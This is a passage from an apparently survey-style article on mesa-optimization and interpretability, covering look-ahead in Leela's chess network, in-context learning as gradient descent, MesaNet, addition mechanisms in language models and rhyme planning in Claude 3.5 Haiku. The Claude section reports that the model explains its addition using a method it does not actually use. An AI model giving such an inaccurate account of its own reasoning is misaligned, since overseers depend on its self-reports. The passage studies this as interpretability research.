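The head in layer 12 also relays information from the fifth and seventh moves, but only in certain kinds of position. It matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the solver has just moved and the solver then plays elsewhere. The effect is similar whether this sequence starts on the first, third or fifth move. The head is also more active in puzzles that end in checkmate, and a neighbouring head is more active in the others. The network therefore reuses the same mechanism at different depths, but the mechanism is specialized for particular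 tactics.

Search requires several candidates, so Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves that the network rated about equally likely. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%. Lowering the probability of one of two leading moves will therefore raise that of the other, even if the network never compares their consequences.

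A better test would examine the value output, which gives one estimate for the whole position. Jenner told Filan about a few puzzles in which either of two first moves led to checkmate. Interfering with one of the moves left the network's estimated chance of winning high, but interfering with both made it drop sharply. This suggests that the network combines the two lines before it produces an output, by something like a logical "or". The group never tested this systematically.

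In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the activations of the newer version of the network into features, such as "a square this knight can reach". For each of the two highest-rated moves in a position, they found the 100 features with the most influence on its probability. The two sets shared only 7% of their features on average, and 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. The network therefore works on several moves in parallel and mostly separately. Separate scores for different moves could still come from heuristics, and the overlap figures don't measure how far ahead each calculation goes.

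### Patterns that span several moves

In a comment on Jenner's 2024 post about the paper, which has the same title, one reader disputed that the network looks ahead at all. The reader suggested that the network may only recognize patterns that involve several moves. It could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, another white piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 or a black knight that guards h4. Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would harm its play too.

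The two explanations predict different behavior in unfamiliar positions. If the training games never included a bishop blocking this checkmate, a network that had only learned the pattern would miss the block, while one that worked through the moves could find it. Jenner replied that there are many degrees of generality in between. A mechanism might handle rook checkmates on one file, rook checkmates on every file, or checkmates by any piece. Jenner placed the network somewhere in the middle, partly because the same attention heads matter in a wide range of positions.

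In September 2024, the same reader tested the objection on puzzles by chess composers, who try to make the first move hard to guess. From 54,424 puzzles that passed a check by Stockfish, the reader selected 1,895 with only one winning move. The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. Longer checkmates should have been harder if the network had calculated them, but it solved those more often than shorter ones. Its estimates of the chance of winning were also unimpressive, at about 40% for the checkmates it solved, however long they were, and about 30% for those it missed. When White was far behind in pieces, the estimate fell to nearly zero, even in puzzles where the network had picked the winning move.

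These results are good evidence that the network rarely calculates such checkmates to the end, but they are less informative about shorter look-ahead. The reader suggested composers may give shorter puzzles more surprising first moves, which would explain why the longer ones were easier. Jenner thought the puzzles were too hard for the network and that it often got the first move right by luck, because the move looked natural. The original study's filter was meant to exclude such cases, since a weaker network would also find a natural-looking move. Jenner and colleagues had repeated their experiments on the filtered puzzles with the value output, which estimates the chance of winning. Patching the third move's square also lowered this estimate, so it depends on the future move in those positions.

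By the end of the exchange, Jenner and the reader disagreed less about the network than about how to describe it. Jenner thought Leela's network was far from both ends of a spectrum that runs from a look-up table to a brute-force tree search with no heuristics. Jenner also expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns, and found it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of its strength. The reader accepted that the puzzle results would fit a mixture of look-ahead and pattern recognition, with pattern recognition contributing most. Cruz also could not determine whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

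Tests of a different network on unfamiliar boards also point to the middle of the spectrum. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer similar to the one from Ruoss and colleagues. They removed from its training data every board with more pieces of one type than a game starts with, such as three white queens, or with two bishops of one colour on squares of the same colour. It completely solved 54.7% of puzzles with such boards, compared with 58.8% of familiar puzzles. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 13.8% were among Stockfish's ten best. Its skill clearly extends beyond the positions it saw in training. But an extra queen may leave a familiar tactic intact, so the puzzle result doesn't show that the transformer calculates.

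### Right answers lost in the last layers

Even when look-ahead produces the right answer, the network may play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined which move the older Leela network would play if it stopped partway. They used the logit lens, which switches off the contributions of all later layers and applies the policy output to what is left. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, layer 9 favoured checks, layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move, and only the full network chose the winning knight sacrifice.

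In many other puzzles, the network ranked the right move first in a middle layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648. They also required the full network to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, to ensure that it could handle the rest of the solution. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced a forcing move with a quiet one.

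The look-ahead mechanism appears to work normally in these positions. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. In 61.6% of the puzzles, the connection from that square to the first move's square mattered more than all the attention head's other connections combined. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 63.4% of cases, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, must have displaced it.

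Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they took scores for king safety, threats and similar concepts from an old version of Stockfish and calculated how much each layer's choice of moves would change them:

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, c is the score for a concept, and the sum runs over all legal moves. Suppose a quiet move raises king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice lowers it by 40. A layer that gives each move 50% scores 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 40 = −10, while a layer that gives the quiet move 90% scores 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 40 = 14. In Leela's network, the late layers shifted from attacking concepts towards safe ones.

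The researchers then changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. They worked out the direction of this change from positions in ordinary play, not puzzles. With the change, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Changes in random directions helped far less.

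This supports the idea that caution displaces the right answer. But with the change, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change must do more than restore lost answers. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so any push towards aggressive play is likely to improve the score. The researchers have not identified which part of the final layer biases the network towards safe moves, and doing so would strengthen the evidence.

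Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in the newer network. White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and another move, a pawn capture, 35.8%. When they switched off a feature that detects White's own pawn near its king, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. They attribute the original error to too much weight on defence, though this is a detailed study of only one position.

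### What the training target would have asked for

The errors do not seem to come from the training objective. Leela's network learned to imitate a search rather than to solve puzzles, so training would have encouraged the errors if the search also preferred the quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have favoured the solution almost every time.

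These positions most likely never came up in training. In the positions that did, a quiet move was presumably right more often than a sacrifice, so a general preference for safety would have reduced the training error. The last layer also makes the network play much better overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the one that stopped a layer earlier was rated only 1670.

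Miłosz and colleagues found a similar tension when they trained a newer Leela network further. The network played against itself without search and learned from the results, with a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network rated highly. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the solution had been its second choice, so there was often little to correct. A version trained only on puzzles improved more on puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in play, so apparently training can improve tactics in puzzles while weakening judgement in ordinary positions.

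### Look-ahead without search

The causal evidence for look-ahead on the filtered puzzles is good. The pattern objection doesn't remove this evidence, because a pattern that includes the rook's future square still represents a future move. But the objection does count against describing the mechanism as a general procedure that could work through any position.

The case for search is much weaker. In the post about the paper, Jenner suspected that the network sometimes compares several lines, but pointed out that it could instead examine one promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line fails. The forgotten puzzles make this alternative more plausible because the network strongly tends towards safe moves, although in those puzzles it prefers them even when the line works.

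In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gave the side to move a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. A search that scored each resulting position with the value output would therefore have ranked the right move above the chosen one. The policy output evidently does not reliably choose moves this way. The comparison somewhat favours the value output, because it gets a new forward pass for each position, while the policy output has to consider every move in a single pass.

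No one has found a mesa-objective in the network either. Jenner did not expect the network to represent the goal of winning compactly, and thought that any search it performs would be specific to chess and full of heuristics. Jenner also said the experiments could not have shown whether the network was really "trying" to win or pursuing something that usually goes along with winning. The value output estimates the chance of winning, but that estimate is a mesa-objective only if the network uses it to choose among options.

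The forgotten puzzles are a further difficulty for detecting an optimizer by finding its search mechanism. A researcher who had found the look-ahead in Leela's network and assumed that it determined the output would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions. Judging by the moves alone, the same researcher would have wrongly concluded that the network could not solve those puzzles, since a small change to one layer was enough to make it solve most of them.

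## Gradient descent inside transformers that learn from examples in the prompt

Researchers have not found a mesa-objective in Leela's network. For a much simpler task, though, they can write a possible inner objective as a formula and check whether a transformer minimizes it. This task is a form of in-context learning, in which a network learns a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

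*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) describes a standard version of the task. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear function, followed by one more input whose output the network has to predict. Each input is a list of 20 numbers, and the function multiplies each number by its own coefficient and adds up the results. Every prompt has new random coefficients, so the network can't do well by memorizing a few functions and needs a method that works for any set of coefficients.

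The best possible method is least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the examples. If several sets of coefficients fit equally well, it picks the set closest to zero. Researchers can therefore compare a network with both the ideal answer and the steps of any procedure that reaches it.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

Let w be the list of coefficients, so that the predicted output for an input x is w·x (multiply the matching numbers and add). With N examples, the squared error is

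L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and one step of gradient descent with step size η changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If w starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after one step is

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

An attention layer computes a very similar sum. Each example position supplies a key and a value, and the position that makes the prediction supplies a query. The layer adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. Ordinary transformers use a function called softmax to turn these matches into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention omits softmax and uses the dot product of key and query as the weight. If the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ, the query is x and the layer multiplies its sum by η/N, its output is exactly the formula above. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022)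 gives transformer parameters that do this, including when w doesn't start at zero.

Suppose the hidden coefficients are (2, 1). The prompt contains two examples, (1, 0) with output 2 and (1, 1) with output 3, and asks for the output at (1, 2), which is 4. With η = 0.5, gradient descent moves w from zero to

0.25 × [2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1)] = (1.25, 0.75)

and predicts 1.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.75. The attention layer never calculates w. Its query matches the two keys with strengths 1 and 3, so it outputs 0.25 × (2 × 1 + 3 × 3), which is also 2.75.

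A second step has to work on the error that remains, so the layer also updates the example positions, subtracting the new prediction from each output. The outputs 2 and 3 become 0.75 and 1. A second layer with the same weights then adds 0.25 × (0.75 × 1 + 1 × 3) = 0.94, for a total of 3.69. Two steps of ordinary gradient descent give the same number by changing the coefficients instead of the data.

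### What trained networks do

Although these weights exist, training might not produce them. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on prompts with ten examples of ten numbers each, and compared it with one gradient step whose size they had tuned for the task. The two made almost identical predictions on 10,000 new prompts, and when inputs were larger than in training, both got worse by the same amount. For this small network, as for modular addition, there is also evidence from the weights. The trained weights matched the constructed ones after a correction for scale, and a layer with the average of the two sets performed as well as either.

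Deeper linear-attention networks did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. Their behaviour matched a variant that the researchers call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every step:

xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ) xⱼ

Here X contains all the inputs in the prompt, I is the identity matrix and γ is a small number. The transformation shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. In a network that applied the same layer twice, averaging the trained and constructed weights again did not increase the error. In a network with five different layers, the predictions still matched but averaging the weights did increase the error, so the evidence for that network is mainly behavioural.

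The match is also weaker for ordinary transformers. A single softmax layer could not equal one gradient step, although two attention heads can roughly cancel the distortion from softmax. The first experiments gave the network each input and its output together at one position. When von Oswald and colleagues put them at separate positions, a two-layer network learned to copy each pair into one position in its first layer and take one gradient step in its second.

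Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained standard transformers with up to 16 layers. On inputs of eight numbers, the predictions of a 16-layer network were very close to least squares. This held even with fewer than eight examples, when many sets of coefficients fit perfectly and the network's predictions matched those of the set closest to zero. With noisy outputs, the network matched ridge regression, which pulls the coefficients towards zero:

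w = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²) I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

In this formula, each row of X is one input, σ² is the variance of the noise, and τ² is the variance of the hidden coefficients. The formula gives the best possible estimate for such data.

These results are weak evidence about gradient descent, because every good method ends at the same answer. One-layer transformers were closer to a single gradient step than to the alternatives, but the fit was poor. Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes to look for intermediate quantities. The probes could read Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients from about layer 12. They did much worse on a network trained with fixed coefficients, which had nothing to learn from the prompt. A calculation would follow this order, but the order fits several algorithms, and probes can't show that the network uses either quantity.

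### Training only to predict the next item

All these networks were trained on regression problems, which might have forced them to learn a regression method. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) used a task closer to language modelling. In each sequence, each list of numbers was the previous list multiplied by a matrix, plus noise. Each sequence had its own fixed matrix, and the network only had to predict the next list.

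A single linear-attention layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly. Deeper networks learned to transform the current item layer by layer to correct for the uneven spread of the data, while also improving the prediction. In the idealized version of this method, enough layers of correction let a single gradient step reach the least-squares answer. The researchers could describe a trained six-layer network with 16 numbers per attention head instead of 3,200, but found the resulting formula hard to interpret.

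Researchers tested whether softmax attention in ordinary seven-layer transformers behaves like linear attention by replacing one layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When items were long enough, this hardly changed the error, except in the first layer, which copies each item next to its successor.

This test also counts against a simpler explanation, that the network finds the past item most similar to the current one and predicts whatever followed it, as attention heads called induction heads do. That method depends on softmax to pick the best match, so linear layers should have broken it. It also gets much worse as items get longer, because close matches become rare, while least squares gets only slightly worse.

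### Faster methods than gradient descent

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that standard transformers improve too quickly from layer to layer to be running gradient descent. They compare them with iterative Newton's method, which builds up an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX:

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ

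The coefficients are then MXᵀy. If S is a single number s, each iteration squares the relative error 1 − sM, because 1 − s(2M − sM²) = (1 − sM)². Gradient descent instead multiplies its error by a constant at each step. In the table, both methods start with an error of 60%, and the constant for gradient descent is 0.6.

| Steps | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
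| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 22% | 13% |
| 3 | 13% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.03% |

Gradient descent and Newton's method approach the same answer, so only their progress toward it can distinguish them. Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer, then fitted a new output layer to each of its layers to get that layer's prediction. For each layer, they found the number of Newton iterations and the number of gradient steps whose errors were most similar to the layer's own. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations than the layer before. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

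They then used inputs whose variance was 100 times greater in half of the directions than in the other half, with new directions for every prompt. Gradient descent is slow on such data because a step small enough for the steep directions makes little progress in the others. It needed about 2,000 steps, which the transformer's 12 layers could hardly perform. The transformer did about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on ordinary data.

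This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent in these networks, but it doesn't establish that they use Newton's method. Another fast algorithm, BFGS, matched the layers similarly, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, meaning one that corrects for the curvature of the error. GD++ also makes this kind of correction. Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work showing that a variant of gradient descent can reach Newton-like speed, and *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) offers an explanation of why transformers resemble Newton's method on linear data. The two sides now disagree mostly about what to call the procedure, since both describe a network that improves its answer over successive layers and adjusts to the shape of the data.

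### Remembering functions from training

A network could also solve the task without fitting a new function at all. If training used only a limited set of functions, it could memorize them and work out which one best explains the prompt. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of functions, M, to see when this happens. The ideal memorizer averages the coefficients it has seen,

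w = Σ pᵢ wᵢ

where the weight pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) and Eᵢ is the total squared error of function i on the examples. This is Bayesian averaging with the M training functions as the only possibilities.

The two methods give very different answers for a new function. Suppose a network has seen only y = x and y = 3x in training, and the prompt contains the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 10) from y = 5x. The squared errors total 80 for y = x and 20 for y = 3x, so with a noise variance of 0.25 the average puts almost all its weight on y = 3x, and more examples would not help. Ridge regression estimates a coefficient of 25/5.25, or about 4.8, and gets closer to 5 with more examples.

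The transformers trained on up to about 64 functions behaved like the memorizer and did badly on new functions. Those trained on more functions behaved more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions by giving the networks more examples of each function. The extra examples made networks below the threshold behave more like the memorizer and networks above it behave more like ridge regression.

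Above the threshold, the networks generalized because they failed to find the best solution for their training objective. That objective covered only the M functions, so the memorizer would have done better on it. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and larger networks had a higher one, presumably because they have more room to memorize. The result fits the argument by Hubinger and colleagues that a general procedure becomes worthwhile as the number of situations grows. It also means that a test for a general procedure has to check whether the network can learn functions from its prompt that were absent from training.

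### Doubts about language models

None of these experiments shows that language models learn from examples this way. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) points out that language models train on natural text, which rarely consists of neat lists of inputs and outputs. The paper also compares the constructed weights with those of LLaMa-7B, a language model from 2023. At LLaMa's size, more than 99.99% of the numbers in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero, but far fewer are close to zero in the real model. The objection based on weights is fairly weak, because a network can store the same information along different directions, which would hide the zeros, and only a few attention heads might be involved.

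Shen and colleagues' test of example order is more informative. Batch gradient descent gives the same result in any order because it adds up the errors on all the examples. The test gave LLaMa-7B eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders, and the model's output probabilities changed with the order. This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, but not every gradient-based method. A model that reads from left to right processes early examples without information from later ones, so a gradient-based method inside it could also depend on order.

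Shen and colleagues also compared learning from the prompt with training LLaMa-7B on the same examples, and found that the two changed the model's outputs differently. But the regression networks fit a small linear model inside their activations rather than imitating training of the whole network. A language model could do the same and still fail this comparison. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is an open hypothesis, and it still seems to be one. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, lists in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to bring under a single theory.

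### MesaNet

If transformers need many layers to approximate least squares, designers could give them a layer that solves it directly. The 2023 paper introduced such a layer, but it had to process a sequence one position at a time, which made training slow. In *MESANET*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) present a version that can process many positions at once and build a language model from it.

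At every position t, the layer finds the matrix Φ that best turns the keys so far into their values. It minimizes

½ Σ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + a penalty for large entries in Φ

with older items counting for less. To do this it keeps two running totals, G = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ and H = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ, and outputs

G(H + Λ)⁻¹q

where q is the query and Λ sets the strength of the penalty. Linear attention would output Gq.

In the earlier example with two data points, G is (5, 3) and H has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Without the penalty, multiplying the query (1, 2) by H⁻¹ gives (−1, 3). A single layer then outputs 5 × (−1) + 3 × 3 = 4, which is the right answer.

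The layer uses the conjugate gradient method to estimate (H + Λ)⁻¹q without calculating the inverse. The method improves the estimate step by step and can stop when the remaining error is small enough, so some sequences take more steps than others. With no steps, the layer reduces to linear attention.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained language models with 140 million to 1 billion parameters. At each size, MesaNet predicted text better than several other recurrent designs and slightly different versions of the same model that used ordinary attention. It was worse than transformers at recalling specific details from the prompt, because it compresses everything it has read into two fixed-size matrices. It also requires more arithmetic than other recurrent designs.

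MesaNet certainly contains an optimizer, but it was built in by design, like the minimum in the Bellman-Ford networks, so it isn't evidence that training produces optimizers. Training still determines the keys and values, and therefore what the layer fits. Someone who wanted to know what MesaNet optimizes could start from a known formula but would still have to find out what the keys and values represent.

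### Is this mesa-optimization?

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". In the 2023 paper, they say they use the term to emphasize that the network acquires the procedure through training. They call their result a toy model of what Hubinger and colleagues described, and say that more work is needed outside this controlled setting.

The single attention layer is a weak example of an optimizer, even though it has the best evidence for gradient descent. If every input is the number 1 and the learning rate η is 1, one gradient step from zero predicts the average of the outputs. That average minimizes squared error, but a network that computes it isn't searching for anything. The layer also never calculates the error L(w), which appears only in the researchers' description of the layer.

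Deeper networks are stronger candidates for mesa-optimizers. In the GD++ construction, each layer reduces the remaining error on each example and passes what is left to the next layer, so the network has an iterative procedure and something close to an explicit inner loss. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, so a trained network that runs many steps of it on an inner model is a mesa-optimizer.

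But this kind of mesa-optimizer lacks most of what makes mesa-optimizers worrying. It searches over the coefficients of a function to fit the current prompt, and it has no preference about anything that happens afterwards. The Sokoban network, which its researchers call an agentic mesa-optimizer, chooses moves instead. Finding this kind of gradient descent in a language model would help explain how the model learns from examples, but would not show that the model has goals.

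Even so, an inner loss can be wrong for a new task. The transformers in the 2023 paper learned to pair every item with the next one, which suits sequences that follow a single rule. When the researchers gave them regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, the networks correctly paired x₁ with y₁ but also paired y₁ with the unrelated x₂. Their error rose over the first few examples before it fell, and they never matched proper regression. Adding a specially trained separator between the examples improved their predictions considerably. Like the mouse that ran to the empty corner, these networks competently optimized an objective that had worked in training, although the only harm here was less accurate predictions.

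## Arithmetic and planned words in large language models

Most of the networks described so far learned a single task from data researchers generated for it. A large language model learns from general text, where sums, rhymes and puzzles are a small part of what it predicts. It may be less likely to learn a general procedure for any of them, since a few rules for common cases would already improve its predictions. Addition is a good test case because networks trained only on modular addition provide a known algorithm to look for.

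### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters answer short problems such as 226 − 68. The models had no extra training in arithmetic. Each number was a single token (the unit in which a model reads and writes text), so the models had to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

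Activation patching revealed a fairly simple route through Llama3-8B, the model the researchers examined most closely. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then raise the score of the right answer. When the researchers fixed everything outside this route at its average value, the model kept 96% of its performance on their measure. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce most of that performance.

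Many of these neurons follow recognizable patterns. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers is even or falls in a certain range. Neurons that depend on both numbers often promote answers directly, while those that depend on one number tend to pass information to later layers. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the scores of a set of answers that includes 158, and their contributions add up, so no single neuron has to pick out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

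An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one heuristic. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems that heuristic applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually lowered accuracy less on other problems. Problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant heuristics than problems it got right, but the heuristics' combined contribution to the right answer was weaker.

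The researchers also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through training. The heuristics built up gradually, and at every stage tested, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. They saw no sudden jump like the one in modular addition.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B. They came to a very different conclusion, that the models add with a form of the Clock algorithm, which treats numbers as angles. They describe the representation of a number a by the list

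B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), ...] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry records the number's size. The T = 10 circle records its last digit, and the T = 2 circle records whether it is odd or even. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring.

To test the description, they gave a model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations for that number with ones calculated from the helix for the right number. In GPT-J this raised the score of the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they used the model's real activations for the right number and 3.1 when they used a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. The helix therefore captures most of the information about a number that GPT-J uses in addition.

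The evidence for the algorithm is less complete. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for a and b to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect it uses the Clock's trigonometric identities, and accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods working together. This gap matters because the Pizza networks start from the same circles as the Clock but combine them differently.

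### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognizable meaning. They traced which features contributed to an output, then checked the result by changing those features in the original model. The method does not explain why attention goes where it does, and it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

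For 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel:

- On the approximate path, features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for "about 36 plus about 60". This activates a feature for sums near 92.
- On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a feature for that pair of digits. This activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Suppose the approximate path favours the ten numbers from 88 to 97. Of these, only 95 ends in 5, so the two paths together give the right answer, even though the estimate of 92 was three too low. Neither path needs to carry a 1. If the estimate were too far off, the method would fail, and the answer would tend to be wrong by exactly ten.

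When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. It had presumably learned this explanation from text about arithmetic, and learned to add in some other way.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside written sums, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A memorized list of answers to written sums would not apply to citations.

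### How far the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies describe the same computation at different levels. On the circle with T = 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Their angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of every number ending in 5. One study could describe a neuron that responds most strongly at that angle as a heuristic, another as a "sum ends in 5" feature, and the third as part of a helix.

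As in modular addition, several circles narrow down the answer. If the circles with T = 2, 5 and 10 have equal weight, answers with the right last digit score 3 and all others score at most 0.5. The line and the circle with T = 100 then have to separate 95 from 85 and 105, much as the approximate path does in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

There is still disagreement about how a model gets from the two numbers to "ends in 5". The Clock would use a calculation that works for any two angles, while Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to look up the pair 6 and 9 in a memorized table. Both methods produce the same representation of the sum, so finding that representation can't show which one a model uses. Looking for components that handle 6 + 9 but not 7 + 8 would be more informative, because a table needs separate entries for the two pairs, whereas the Clock treats them alike once it has added the angles.

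The evidence against a single algorithm is stronger for arithmetic as a whole than for addition alone. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each of the four basic operations were unique to that operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix worked less well for multiplying by 1.5 and for dividing by 5. All these results also depend on how a model reads numbers. A model that reads each digit as a separate token must combine the digits, and may use another method.

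The phrase "bag of heuristics" also makes what the models have learned sound less reliable than it is. The rule for last digits is always right, as it is for the products in *Faith and Fate*, and combining it with a good enough estimate gives a parallel shortcut rather than a statistical one.

### Symbols and their positions

More recent work supports the algorithmic side, though it concerns how models represent a problem rather than how they solve it. A general procedure for subtraction has to distinguish 4 − 7 from 7 − 4. If a network simply added its representations of the two numbers, both problems would look the same. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks solve this problem by combining each item, or filler, with its position, or role:

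representation = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a filler and rᵢ is its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. W stretches the result and b shifts it. In the simplest case, the first number's role is (1, 0), the second's is (0, 1), and each filler is the number itself. Then 4 − 7 becomes (4, 7), and 7 − 4 becomes (7, 4).

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the activations of seven language models. Replacing the real activations with the equation's output left the models' behaviour largely unchanged. In a detailed study of one model, GPT-OSS-20b, the equation worked for arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The researchers could also edit the model's internal representation of a sentence. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read about a clever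 lawyer.

The fitted equation also worked for combinations it had not been fitted to, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. This is evidence against a separate memorized code for every word in every position. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism, in which some attention heads convert words into abstract variables and others continue patterns over those variables. But a bag of heuristics could also use inputs organized by role, so neither result shows that a model runs a general algorithm on them.

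### A rhyme chosen before its line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then pick one that rhymes, which is possible because language models write one token at a time.

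Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model more likely to end with "habit", and the words before the rhyme changed to fit. Inserting a feature for a word from another poem could also change the ending. With "green" inserted, the model followed "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall," with "And all the world is wet and green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

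In the carrot couplet, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while inserting "green" changed the final word only when the researchers did it at the newline. They tested each position separately in just this poem. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, which may be because their transcoder missed some plans or because the model does not always plan.

These experiments show look-ahead, because a representation of a future word affects the words before it. They come close to search in one respect, since two candidate endings are active at once. But Lindsey and colleagues did not find the model composing a line for each candidate and comparing the results. One ending may have been more strongly associated with the first line.

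### Tests in other models

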